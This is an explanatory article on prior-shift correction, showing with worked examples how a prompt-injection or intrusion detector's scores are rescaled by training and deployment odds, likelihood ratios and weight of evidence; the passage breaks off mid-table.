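# Correcting a classifier's odds for the training ratio when attacks are rarer in deployment

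## Why does a detector's probability go wrong when attacks are rarer than in training?

Prior-shift correction adjusts a classifier's output probabilities when the thing it looks for is rarer or more common in use than in its training data. A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples to sort inputs into classes. A detector is a classifier with two classes, attacks and benign inputs. Some detectors screen the text that reaches a language model for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in the text to redirect the model. Others watch a computer network for break-ins. A typical detector gives each input a score between 0 and 1, which its users treat as the probability that the input is an attack. An operator who needs a yes or no chooses a threshold, and the detector flags every input that scores at or above it.

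The training ratio is the ratio of attacks to benign examples in the training data, such as 1:1. The attack rate, also called the base rate or prevalence, is the share of inputs in deployment that are attacks. Attacks are seldom equally common in training and deployment. If developers fit a detector at 1:1 and an operator runs it where one input in 1,000 is an attack, its scores will be much too high, even if the developers made no mistake.

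### One detector at two attack rates

Suppose a detector flags 90% of attacks (its true-positive rate, or recall) and 5% of benign inputs (its false-positive rate). In a test on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign inputs, it flags 900 attacks and 50 benign inputs. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 900 out of 950, or about 95%.

Now an operator runs the same detector on a million inputs, of which one in 1,000 is an attack. The detector again flags 900 of the 1,000 attacks, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the 999,000 benign inputs, or 49,950. Of its 50,850 flags, 900 are correct, or about 1.8%.

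| | Attacks | Benign inputs | Total | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced set, flagged | 900 | 50 | 950 | 94.7% |
| Balanced set, not flagged | 100 | 950 | 1,050 | 9.5% |
| Deployment, flagged | 900 | 49,950 | 50,850 | 1.8% |
| Deployment, not flagged | 100 | 949,050 | 949,150 | 0.01% |

The detector still catches nine attacks in ten and wrongly flags one benign input in twenty, but benign inputs now outnumber attacks 999 to 1. Stefan Axelsson made this point about network intrusion detection in 1999. The chance that an unflagged input is an attack also changes, from almost one in ten on the balanced set to about one in 9,500 in deployment.

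### Bayes' rule in odds form

The arithmetic gets simpler in odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), so a probability of 0.5 is odds of 1:1 and a probability of 0.9 is odds of 9:1. In the table, the odds that a flagged input is an attack are the attack column divided by the benign column. Each of those counts is the size of the class times the rate at which the detector flags it, which gives

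$$\frac{900}{50} = \frac{0.90}{0.05} \times \frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000} = 18 \times 1$$

on the balanced set and

$$\frac{900}{49{,}950} = \frac{0.90}{0.05} \times \frac{1{,}000}{999{,}000} = 18 \times \frac{1}{999}$$

in deployment. The 18 is the same in both lines. It is the likelihood ratio of a flag: how many times more probable a flag is if the input is an attack than if it is benign. The other factor is the prior odds, the odds that an input is an attack before the detector has examined it. Their product is the posterior odds, the odds after the examination. For any observation D, whether a flag, a particular score or a word in the text, the general rule is

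$$\frac{P(\text{attack} \mid D)}{P(\text{benign} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{attack})}{P(D \mid \text{benign})} \times \frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{benign})}$$

or, in words, posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds. This is Bayes' rule. The more familiar version computes P(attack | D) as P(D | attack) P(attack) / P(D). Writing the same line for the benign class and dividing one by the other cancels P(D), the overall probability of the observation, and leaves the odds form.

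Szolovits (1999), in *Detectors should be characterized by likelihood ratios, not posterior probabilities*, used the rule to show how much the probability of an attack after an alarm depends on the prior odds. His imaginary intrusion detector catches every attack and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless cases, so its likelihood ratio is 100. For the computer of a student with a slow dial-up connection, he put the prior odds of an intrusion at 1:10,000, so an alarm means about a 1% chance of a real one. He then supposed that the same detector goes off on a machine in the school's IT department after hackers at the school have announced that they will bring down its computers. The prior odds there are 1:2, so the chance is about 98%.

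*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tests programs that search the record of an AI agent's tool calls for signs that an attacker has taken the agent over. One of them, a logistic regression, flagged 77.1% of the hijacked runs in a synthetic benchmark and 19.2% of the harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of about 4. The test pool held 831 hijacked runs and 825 harmless ones, which gives a precision of about 80%. At a 2% attack rate, the prior odds are 1:49, precision falls to 7.6%, and the detector raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random hijacked run above a random harmless one, was a respectable 0.879. AUROC does not depend on the attack rate, so it does not reflect this drop in precision.

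Even a much better detector has low precision when attacks are rare enough. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) fine-tuned a language model to detect prompt injections and got an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 0.98 on held-out data. They calculated that its precision would be 89.3% with nine benign prompts per injection, but 7.0% with 999. By Bayes' rule, both figures correspond to the same likelihood ratio of about 75. Neither team observed the low precision in live traffic. They calculated it from the detectors' true- and false-positive rates, assuming those rates stay the same when attacks become rare.

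### Why training data hold so many attacks

Developers avoid training on a sample of real traffic because it contains so few attacks. At one attack per 1,000 inputs, they would have to label about a million inputs to find 1,000 attacks. A useless detector that never flags anything would also be right 99.9% of the time on that sample.

There is also a statistical reason to over-represent rare events in training data. King and Zeng (2001) explained it in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, written for political scientists who study wars. Their data set had 303,814 observations, one for each pair of countries in each year since the Second World War, and the two countries were at war in only 1,042 of them. In logistic regression, an observation with predicted probability π adds information about the model's coefficients in proportion to π(1−π), which is largest at π = 0.5 and close to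 zero when π is tiny. If the model has any explanatory power, wars will tend to have higher π than peaceful pairs, so one more war adds more information than one more peaceful pair. King and Zeng therefore advised collecting all the wars and a small random sample of the rest, which they estimated could save as much as 99% of the variable costs of data collection.

Developers of attack detectors do much the same, and often create artificial attacks as well. Shire and Kim's training set has 27,093 prompts, of which 53% are injections. They sampled to balance the classes, and used a language model to paraphrase real examples of the two attack types with the fewest labelled examples. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) describes a detector for documents that a language model retrieves while answering a query. Its developers fine-tuned it on one attacked and one clean document per query, although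 they estimated the ratio in deployment at about 1:9. They wanted the detector to rely on the content of each document, and feared that training on imbalanced data would make it fit the imbalance instead.

Test data tends to have the same mix of attacks and benign samples as training data. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples in every test set that held both classes. None of the eleven evaluations varied that share. If a detector's training and test data both contain about 50% attacks, its scores can look perfectly accurate in the test because they are accurate for that mix.

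Medical researchers sampled this way long before prompt-injection detectors existed. In a case-control study, they gather people who have a disease (the cases) and people who don't (the controls), often in equal numbers, and compare their histories. For example, *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) compared 709 lung-cancer patients in London hospitals with 709 patients who had other diseases, matched by sex and age group. In 1936–9, the annual death rate from lung cancer among men in England and Wales was 10.6 per 100,000, so a random sample of 100,000 men would have produced only about eleven deaths in a year, too few for a useful comparison.

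In Doll and Hill's study, 647 of the 649 men with lung cancer had been smokers, and so had 622 of the 649 male controls. Of these 1,269 smokers, 51% had lung cancer. That figure is so high only because Doll and Hill recruited one cancer patient for every control, so it isn't a male smoker's chance of having lung cancer. Yet a classifier fitted to those records, with smoking as its only input, would output 0.51 for every smoker. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker's *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* introduced the problem for machine learning with this kind of study, in which half the people are sick and half are healthy. A model trained on such data gives probabilities that hold for a population in which half the people are sick.

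### How the training ratio gets into the score

Nobody tells a detector what the training ratio is. The ratio comes in through the loss, the measure of error that training pushes down. The usual choice is cross-entropy. If the detector gives an input the score p, the loss is −log p when the input is an attack and −log(1−p) when it is benign, so a confident mistake costs a great deal. Consider all the training examples that look alike to the detector, and let q be the share of them that are attacks. Their average loss is

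$$-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to p equal to zero gives p = q. The loss is therefore lowest when the score equals the share of attacks among the training examples that look like this one. That share depends on how many attacks the developers included in the training set.

Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, proved this for neural networks with any number of classes, for both cross-entropy and squared error. The proof applies at the minimum of the loss, which a real network approaches only with enough data and capacity. They also suggested a check. If the outputs are good probabilities, the average output for each class over the training data should equal that class's share of the data. A detector trained at 1:1 should therefore give its training examples an average score of 0.5.

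Suppose the detector from the table can tell only two kinds of input apart, the kind it flags and the kind it doesn't. Trained with cross-entropy on the 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign inputs, it will give the first kind a score of 0.947 and the second 0.095, the values in the table's last column. Over the 2,000 training examples, these scores add up to 1,000, the true number of attacks. The detector is calibrated for this population, meaning that a share p of the inputs with score p are attacks.

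Over the million inputs in deployment, the same two scores add up to about 139,000 attacks, when there are actually 1,000. Most of the excess comes from the 949,150 inputs that the detector does not flag. Each gets a score of 0.095, but the true share of attacks among them is about 0.0001. An operator who watches only the flags would miss this part of the error, but it matters to anyone who adds up scores to estimate the number of attacks, or who weighs a 9.5% risk against the cost of human review.

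Training a detector on more data at the same 1:1 ratio would not help. With ten times as many examples, its scores would only get closer to the values that are right when half the inputs are attacks. The error also isn't caused by confusing attacks with benign inputs, since the 139,000 comes from a detector whose true- and false-positive rates are exactly what its developers measured.

For a detector at the minimum of its loss, Bayes' rule gives the make-up of each score:

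$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{P(\text{input} \mid \text{attack})}{P(\text{input} \mid \text{benign})} \times \frac{\text{attacks in training}}{\text{benign examples in training}}$$

The developers chose the last factor, the training odds, for their own convenience, and the operator has no reason to want it in the answer. But the detector outputs a single number with all the factors already multiplied together, so the operator needs to know which part of the score stays the same when the attack rate changes.

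## How does dividing by the training odds correct the score?

A score is the likelihood ratio multiplied by the prior odds. If each class looks the same in deployment as in training, only the prior odds change when attacks become rarer. An operator can therefore correct the score by dividing it by the training odds and multiplying it by the deployment odds.

Let s be the detector's score, and p the probability that holds at the attack rate in deployment. The odds of the score, s/(1−s), are the likelihood ratio times the training odds, so dividing them by the training odds leaves the likelihood ratio alone:

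$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{s}{1-s} \div \text{training odds}$$

Multiplying it by the deployment odds gives the posterior odds that hold in deployment:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{deployment odds} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\text{deployment odds}}{\text{training odds}}$$

Odds o convert back to the probability o/(1+o). The correction is arithmetic on the detector's output and doesn't change the detector.

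### A score of 0.99 from two detectors

Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of attacks and benign inputs gives an input a score of 0.99. The posterior odds are 0.99/0.01 = 99, and dividing by the training odds of 1 gives a likelihood ratio of 99. If one input in 1,000 is an attack in deployment, the deployment odds are 1:999. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives corrected odds of 99/999, or about 0.099, which is a probability of 9.0%.

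Suppose a second detector, trained with one attack for every nine benign examples, gives the same score. The posterior odds are again 99, but the training odds are 1/9, so the likelihood ratio is 99 × 9 = 891. The corrected odds are 891/999, and the probability is 47%. Because attacks were the minority in training, a score of 0.99 requires a likelihood ratio nine times as large.

The correction also fixes the scores of the detector that flags 90% of attacks and 5% of benign inputs. For flagged inputs, the odds fall from 18 to 18/999, which lowers the score from 0.947 to about 1.8%. For unflagged inputs, the score falls from 0.095 to about one in 9,500. Over the million inputs in deployment, the corrected scores add up to 1,000, the true number of attacks, whereas the raw scores add up to 139,000.

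It is tempting to skip the odds and scale the probability directly. Attacks made up 50% of the training data and make up 0.1% of the traffic, so why not divide every score by 500? That would turn 0.99 into 0.2%, when the right answer is 9.0%. In the other direction, where attacks are more common in deployment than in training, scaling can push a probability above 1. Tasche (2013), in *The Law of Total Odds*, objected to a method of this kind for that reason. Odds have no upper limit, so multiplying them never produces an impossible value. Tasche describes the likelihood ratio as "relative odds", the odds after the observation divided by the odds before it, and builds his method on their being the same in both populations. (He puts the benign class on top, so his ratio is the inverse of the one used here.)

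### In log-odds the correction is a constant

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{s}{1-s} + \ln(\text{deployment odds}) - \ln(\text{training odds})$$

The last two terms don't depend on the input, so they add up to a constant for each detector, −6.91 for the one trained at 1:1 and −4.71 for the one trained at 1:9. A score of 0.99 has log-odds of 4.60. Adding the constants gives −2.31 and −0.11, which convert to the same 9.0% and 47% as before. Many neural networks compute log-odds first and convert them into a score in a final step, so a developer can add the constant just before that step.

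A fixed shift in log-odds changes some probabilities much more than others. With the detector trained at 1:1, a score of 0.5 falls to 0.1%, a score of 0.99 to 9.0%, and a score of 0.9999 only to 91%. Small differences between high scores can therefore become large after the correction. The correction doesn't change the size of an error in the log-odds, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out, but it can increase or reduce the resulting error in the probability.

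In *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) fitted two random forests (classifiers that average the votes of many decision trees) to simulated data from which they had removed 97% of the majority class. The forests differed in one setting, and their highest scores were 0.984 and 0.952. The correction lowered those scores to 0.649 and 0.373. The scores were already far apart in odds before the correction, at about 62:1 for 0.984 and 20:1 for 0.952.

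Logistic regression makes the constant easy to place. Its log-odds are a sum, an intercept plus a coefficient times each feature of the input, so the whole correction goes into the intercept. King and Zeng give it as

$$\text{corrected intercept} = \text{fitted intercept} - \ln\left[\left(\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\right)\left(\frac{\bar{y}}{1-\bar{y}}\right)\right]$$

where τ is the share of events in the population and ȳ their share in the sample. The second factor in the brackets is the training odds, and the first is one divided by the deployment odds. If King and Zeng had fitted a model to all 1,042 wars in their data and an equal number of peaceful pairs, they would have had to subtract ln(290.6), or 5.67. The other coefficients need no change, so the model's estimate of how much a shared border, say, raises the odds of war is the same either way. The result is old. By King and Zeng's account,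 epidemiologists usually credit it to Prentice and Pyke (1979), and econometricians to Manski and Lerman (1977), who in turn credited an unpublished comment by Daniel McFadden.

### Several classes

Saerens and colleagues derived the correction for any number of classes. Write ω₁, ω₂ and so on for the classes, x for the input, and a subscript t for anything that belongs to the training population. Bayes' rule, solved for the probability of the input within a class, gives

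$$p_t(x \mid \omega_i) = \frac{p_t(\omega_i \mid x)\, p_t(x)}{p_t(\omega_i)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad p(x \mid \omega_i) = \frac{p(\omega_i \mid x)\, p(x)}{p(\omega_i)}$$

in training and in deployment. They assume that the two left-hand sides are equal. Setting the right-hand sides equal and solving for the new posterior gives

$$p(\omega_i \mid x) = \frac{p_t(x)}{p(x)} \times \frac{p(\omega_i)}{p_t(\omega_i)} \times p_t(\omega_i \mid x)$$

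Nobody knows the first factor, which compares how common this exact input is in the two populations. But it is the same for every class, and the new probabilities must add up to 1, which fixes its value. The result is their equation 4:

$$p(\omega_i \mid x) = \frac{\dfrac{p(\omega_i)}{p_t(\omega_i)}\, p_t(\omega_i \mid x)}{\displaystyle\sum_j \dfrac{p(\omega_j)}{p_t(\omega_j)}\, p_t(\omega_j \mid x)}$$

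The formula multiplies each class's score by the ratio of its new share to its old share, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With two classes, dividing the expression for attacks by the expression for benign inputs cancels the denominator and leaves the odds formula above. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved the two-class case in a similar way. He noted that trying to find the probability of an input within each class separately leaves more unknowns than equations, but that the correction needs only the ratio of the two probabilities.

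The formula is still in use, sometimes under other names. Heiser, Allikivi and Kull (2021) call it the Prior Probability Adjuster in *Shift Happens*. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) derives it again, but with a slip in the appendix. The derivation requires the probability of the input given the class to be the same in both populations, but the appendix equates the probability of the class given the input. If that probability were the same in both, the scores would already be right.

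With more than two classes, the correction can change which inputs seem most likely to be attacks. Suppose a classifier is trained on equal numbers of benign inputs, prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts by a user to talk a model out of its safety rules), but the shares in deployment are 99%, 0.2% and 0.8%. If the classifier gives one input scores of 0.08, 0.90 and 0.02, the corrected probabilities are 97.6% benign, 2.2% injection and 0.2% jailbreak. For a second input with scores of 0.10, 0.02 and 0.88, they are 93.3%, 0.04% and 6.6%. Before the correction, the first input was slightly more likely than the second to be an attack (92% against 90%). After it, the first is less likely (2.4% against 6.7%), because injections are rarer than jailbreaks in deployment but were equally common in training.

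A score of zero stays at zero after the correction, whatever the class's new share. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) discusses classifiers that first narrow the list of possible classes and then spread the probability over those that remain. If the first step drops the right class, no correction of this kind can restore it.

### Which training odds to divide by

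The correct divisor is the odds of attack that the detector was effectively fitted to, which may differ from the odds in the raw data. Developers often change the balance of attacks to benign examples before fitting the model. They may discard benign examples (undersampling), repeat attacks (oversampling), or weight errors on attacks more heavily in the loss (class weights).

A class weight works like extra copies. Suppose a share q of the training examples that look alike to the detector are attacks, and the developers multiply the loss on attacks by w. The average loss is then

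$$-w\,q \log s - (1-q)\log(1-s)$$

which is lowest when s/(1−s) = w × q/(1−q). The weight multiplies the posterior odds, just as w times as many attacks would. The documentation of PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, explains its weight setting in the same way: with 100 positive and 300 negative examples, a weight of 3 makes the loss act as if there were 300 positives. The effective training odds are 1:1, although the data files hold 1:3.

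The table shows what a score of 0.99 means after different treatments of the same 1,000 attacks and 9,000 benign examples.

| Treatment | Effective training odds | Likelihood ratio | Probability at one attack per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1:9 | 891 | 47% |
| Keep only 1,000 benign examples | 1:1 | 99 | 9.0% |
| Use every attack nine times | 1:1 | 99 | 9.0% |
| Weight attacks by 9 | 1:1 | 99 | 9.0% |
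| Keep 1,000 benign examples and weight attacks by 9 | 9:1 | 11 | 1.1% |

An operator who doesn't know that the developers balanced the data, and so divides by the raw ratio of 1:9, will get 47% instead of the correct 9.0%.

For undersampling there is a ready-made formula. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015), in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, derived it from the sampling step. The developers keep all the attacks and a random share β of the benign examples. Consider examples that look alike, of which a share p were attacks before sampling. All of that share remains, but of the benign share, 1−p, only β(1−p) does. The share of attacks among the remaining examples, which a well-fitted detector will output as its score, is

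$$s = \frac{p}{p + \beta(1-p)}$$

Solving for p gives

$$p = \frac{\beta s}{\beta s - s + 1}$$

In terms of odds, the correction is p/(1−p) = β × s/(1−s). If a company labels a million inputs from its own traffic, finds 1,000 attacks and keeps 1,000 of the 999,000 benign inputs, β is 1/999 and a score of 0.99 becomes a probability of 9.0%, as before.

The formula recovers the probability in the data before sampling, which matches the probability in deployment only if those data had the deployment attack rate. In the table's second row, β is 1/9, and the formula turns 0.99 into 92%, which is correct for the original collection of 1,000 attacks and 9,000 benign examples. For traffic with one attack per 1,000 inputs, the operator still has to adjust the result for the change in attack odds from 1:9 to 1:999, which again gives 9.0%.

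Developers can also undo the imbalance with weights during training. King and Zeng describe weighting each event by τ/ȳ and each non-event by (1−τ)/(1−ȳ), which gives a balanced sample the population's mix in the fit. The scores then already apply to the population, so correcting them again would turn the 9.0% into about 0.01%.

In deep networks, class weights may have less effect than developers intend. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that class weights change a network's predictions early in training, but that the effect fades if the network can separate the training examples perfectly. Once the loss on every example is close to zero, multiplying the loss on some examples by nine makes little difference. Some common training techniques, such as a penalty on large coefficients, restored part of the effect. A follow-up, *Understand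 the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), compared deep networks with and without a weighted loss on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and reported no difference. For the table's fourth row, the effective odds could therefore be anywhere from 1:9 to 1:1, and the likelihood ratio anywhere from 891 to 99.

Richard and Lippmann's check on average scores can help developers tell how far the weights took effect, if they apply it to examples held out of training. If the weights took full effect, the average score should be about 0.5 over equal numbers of held-out attacks and benign examples. If the weights had no effect, the average should be about 0.1 over a held-out set with the raw 1:9 mix.

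Sampling inside the learning algorithm can also make the training odds unclear. In a balanced random forest, each tree trains on the same number of random draws from each class, made with replacement, so a tree gets only about 63% of the distinct attacks, some more than once. Phelps and colleagues concluded that the undersampling formula, which assumes that every attack is kept, does not suit this algorithm. They did not settle how much the repeated copies influence a tree, so the effective odds are hard to determine.

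Some classifiers have no training ratio. For example, an operator may ask a general-purpose language model for the probability that a text is an attack, without training it on examples of the task. According to *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, the prior to divide by is then the one implicit in the model's answers. The operator can't find this prior in a record of the training data and has to estimate it from the answers.

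### What the correction leaves alone

With two classes, the corrected probability always rises with the original score, so the correction doesn't change how the inputs rank. The AUROC therefore stays the same, as do the pairs of true- and false-positive rates an operator can choose from by setting the threshold.

Unlike the correction, undersampling can change the ranking, because the detector learns from different data. Undersampling spreads out the low probabilities, which makes likely and unlikely cases easier to tell apart, but it also leaves fewer examples, which makes the estimates noisier. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues worked out when the first effect outweighs the second and tested the condition on simulated data with 5% positives. For the 89% of test points that met the condition, balancing the training data raised the rank correlation between estimated and true probabilities from 0.30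 to 0.75. For the other points, the correlation rose only from 0.75 to 0.78.

Since the order of the inputs is fixed, an operator who needs only a yes or no can move the threshold and leave the scores uncorrected. Flagging every input whose corrected probability is at least t gives the same decisions as flagging every raw score of at least t′, where

$$\frac{t'}{1-t'} = \frac{t}{1-t} \times \frac{\text{training odds}}{\text{deployment odds}}$$

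If the classifier was trained at 1:1 and one in 1,000 deployment inputs is an attack, a threshold of 0.5 on the corrected probability is equivalent to 0.999 on the raw score. The best threshold may be lower, and Elkan shows how to derive it from the harm done by each kind of error. If a missed attack does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, and correct decisions do none, the operator should flag every input with corrected odds of at least 1:20, a probability of about 4.8%. This is equivalent to a raw score of 0.980, so the operator would flag the input that scored 0.99, although it has only a 9.0% probability of being an attack.

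Saerens and colleagues measured how much the correction improves accuracy when the threshold stays at 0.5. They trained a small neural network on 500 artificial examples of each of two classes, then tested it on sets of 1,000 in which the first class made up between 10% and 90%. At 10%, the uncorrected network classified 90.1% of the examples correctly, barely more than the 90% it would have got by always naming the more common class. With the correction, using the true class shares, it got 94.0%. Moving the threshold on the raw scores from 0.5 to 0.9 would have produced the same gain. At 50%, where there was nothing to correct, accuracy was 87.0% with or without the correction.

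Neither method makes a detector better at telling attacks from benign inputs. The detector that flags 90% of attacks and 5% of benign inputs outputs only two scores, which the correction turns into 1.8% and about 0.01%. If its operator corrects the scores but keeps the alarm threshold at 0.5, the detector will never raise an alarm because both scores fall below the threshold.

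## What does it mean for a detector to report evidence rather than probability?

A developer could stop after dividing by the training odds and have the detector output the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 99 holds whether attacks make up a tenth of the traffic or a millionth, but the corrected probability of 9.0% is right only when one input in 1,000 is an attack. Szolovits wanted intrusion detectors to report ratios for this reason, though the idea is much older than intrusion detection.

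### Weight of evidence

I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with Alan Turing on German codes, called the logarithm of this ratio the weight of evidence. In *Weight of Evidence*, Good states that adding an observation's weight of evidence to the log-odds before the observation gives the log-odds after it. Turing proposed the ban as a unit for a factor of ten. A tenth of a ban, called a deciban, is a factor of about 5/4, which Good thought was about the smallest difference in evidence that a person can perceive.

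In decibans, a likelihood ratio of 99 is about 20 and prior odds of 1:999 are about −30. Their sum is −10, or odds of about 1:10, which matches the earlier 9.0%. *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (Good, 1950) gives the example of a crime in London. Before any evidence, the odds that a particular Londoner did it are about −70 decibans, so it takes 90 decibans of evidence to reach odds of 100 to 1 on guilt.

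Good started from two requirements for a weight of evidence. The weight should depend only on how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and how probable it is if the hypothesis is false, and the final probability should depend only on the weight and the initial probability. It follows that the weight is a function of the likelihood ratio, and if the weights of successive pieces of evidence are to add up, that function has to be the logarithm. The rise in probability does not meet these requirements, because the same rise takes different likelihood ratios depending on the initial probability. A rise of 0.25 takes a ratio of 3 from 0.5 and an infinite ratio from 0.75, and it is impossible from 0.9.

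Turing also found that the average likelihood ratio in favour of a wrong hypothesis is 1. Developers can use this to check a detector, whose ratios should average 1 over benign inputs. The detector that flags 90% of attacks and 5% of benign inputs gives a ratio of 18 to the benign inputs it flags and 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105, to the other 95%. The average is 0.05 × 18 + 0.95 × (0.10/0.95) = 1.

### Can evidence stand without a prior?

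Good was a Bayesian and always meant the weight to be added to prior log-odds. Others have tried to do without the prior. In 1965 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed the law of likelihood, which says that an observation supports one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first. On many accounts, including the statistician Richard Royall's, the likelihood ratio also measures the strength of that support. Hacking, in his review *Likelihood*, credited A. W. F. Edwards with the first systematic monograph by a scientist in favour of this approach, published in 1972. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* lists Edwards and Royall as prominent likelihoodists and also cites work by Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober. Likelihoodists hold that statisticians should assess only how far the evidence favours one hypothesis over another, and only where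 the likelihoods are objective.

Hacking himself came to doubt that a likelihood ratio of a given size means the same thing in every application. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) accepts his objection and looks for a way to recalibrate the ratio so that it does. An operator can use the ratio without this recalibration. If a detector's ratios are accurate, a ratio of 99 multiplies the odds of an attack by 99 in every application, whether or not it represents the same "amount" of evidence each time.

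A more practical objection, which Gandenberger makes in *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist*, is that there is no good way to get from likelihood ratios to beliefs or actions without prior probabilities. I think most people who use likelihood ratios in their work would agree.

 They take the prior from somebody other than the person who reports the ratio.

### The expert gives the ratio, the court supplies the prior

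A DNA analyst can estimate how probable a match is if the defendant left the trace and how probable it is if a stranger did. The odds that the defendant left it, before considering the DNA, depend on alibis, witnesses and motives, which the court judges. The analyst therefore reports only the ratio of these two probabilities, for instance that the findings are 1,000 times more likely if the defendant left the trace than if a stranger did. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) lists the Royal Statistical Society, the American Statistical Association and the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes among the bodies that advocate this practice.

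Some laboratories report the ratio in words. On a scale that Morrison and colleagues base on the European network's guideline, a ratio from 10 to 100 is "moderate support", one from 1,000 to 10,000 is "strong", and one of a million or more is "extremely strong". The cut-offs are arbitrary and easy to mix up. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (Negroni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the same guideline but calls a ratio between 1,000 and 10,000 "moderately strong", which is one step lower.

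The developer of an attack detector is in the analyst's position, and the operator is in the court's. The developer knows how the detector behaves on attacks and on benign inputs, while the operator knows the traffic and how much harm a missed attack or a false alarm would do.

### Calibrated ratios in speaker recognition

Speaker recognition made it standard engineering practice for the program to report the evidence and the user to supply the prior odds. The programs compare two recordings to assess whether the same person is speaking in both. A bank that checks callers by voice expects most of them to be genuine, while an investigator who searches thousands of calls for one suspect expects almost none to match. Both can use the same program if it outputs log-likelihood ratios, because each can add their own prior log-odds.

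A number that a program labels a log-likelihood-ratio (LLR) may not be one. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (Noé, Nautsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the field's definition of calibration, which has become a slogan: "the LLR of the LLR is the LLR". If a detector is calibrated, the fraction of attacks that receive a likelihood ratio of 99 must be 99 times the fraction of benign inputs that do.

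This requirement restricts what a calibrated detector's outputs can look like. If the log-ratios of attacks are normally distributed, those of benign inputs must also be normally distributed, with the same variance and the opposite mean. In natural logarithms, the variance must be twice the mean for attacks. Good worked out an example in decibans. If the average weight for true cases is 16 decibans, which corresponds to a ratio of 40, about a sixth of true cases will still have a ratio below 2.5, and another sixth will have one above 630. He called this spread "disturbing" for radar, where the same mathematics applies.

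To measure the quality of the ratios, Niko Brümmer and Johan du Preez proposed the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, in 2006. With N_a attacks and N_b benign inputs in a labelled test set, it is

$$C_{\text{llr}} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N_a}\sum_{\text{attacks}} \log_2\left(1+\frac{1}{LR}\right) + \frac{1}{N_b}\sum_{\text{benign}} \log_2\left(1+LR\right)\right]$$

A lower Cllr is better. The first sum penalises low ratios for attacks, and the second penalises high ratios for benign inputs. A benign input with a ratio of 1/99 adds 0.01 to its sum, one with a ratio of 99 adds 6.6, and one with a ratio of 9,999 adds 13.3. A single benign input with an infinite ratio, which corresponds to a score of exactly 1, makes Cllr infinite. Because each class has its own average, the proportion of attacks in the test set doesn't affect Cllr. Cllr is the cross-entropy loss, measured in bits, with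 the two classes weighted equally.

A detector that gives every input a ratio of 1 provides no evidence and has a Cllr of 1, so a detector with a higher Cllr is worse than no detector for anyone who uses its ratios without correcting them. The detector that gives a ratio of 18 to flagged inputs and 0.105 to the rest has a Cllr of 0.38. If its developers overstated the evidence by squaring both ratios, to 324 and 0.011, its Cllr would rise to 0.54, but its AUROC would stay the same because the ranking of inputs would not change.

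### A threshold from costs and prior odds

Under Elkan's rule, an operator flags an input whose posterior odds exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Moving the prior odds to the other side gives a threshold for the ratio:

$$LR > \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}} \times \frac{P(\text{benign})}{P(\text{attack})}$$

The detector supplies the left side, and the operator supplies the right. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and one input in 1,000 is an attack, the threshold is 1/1,000 × 999, or about 1. The operator should then flag any input that looks even slightly more like an attack than like benign traffic, although an input right at the threshold has only a 0.1% chance of being an attack. If a miss is only 20 times as bad, the threshold is about 50.

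Whether a detector is worth running can depend on how much a miss costs relative to a false alarm. Over a million inputs with 1,000 attacks, the detector with the likelihood ratio of 18 misses 100 attacks and raises 49,950 false alarms. If a false alarm costs one unit and a miss costs 1,000, the errors cost 149,950 units, compared with a million without a detector. If a miss costs 20 units, they cost 51,950, compared with 20,000 without a detector. The ratio of 18 is above the threshold of 1 in the first case and below the threshold of 50 in the second, so comparing the ratio with the threshold gives the right answer in both.

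### Combining detectors

Suppose two detectors trained at 1:1 both give an input a score of 0.99, so that each ratio is 99. The detectors are independent within each class if, among attacks, the output of one is no help in predicting the output of the other, and the same holds among benign inputs. (Over all inputs together they will agree often, because both respond to attacks.) In that case the ratios multiply to 9,801. The operator then applies the deployment odds once. At one attack per 1,000 inputs, other ways of combining the two outputs go badly wrong:

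| Method | Odds of an attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the ratios, then apply the deployment odds | 9,801/999 = 9.8 | 91% |
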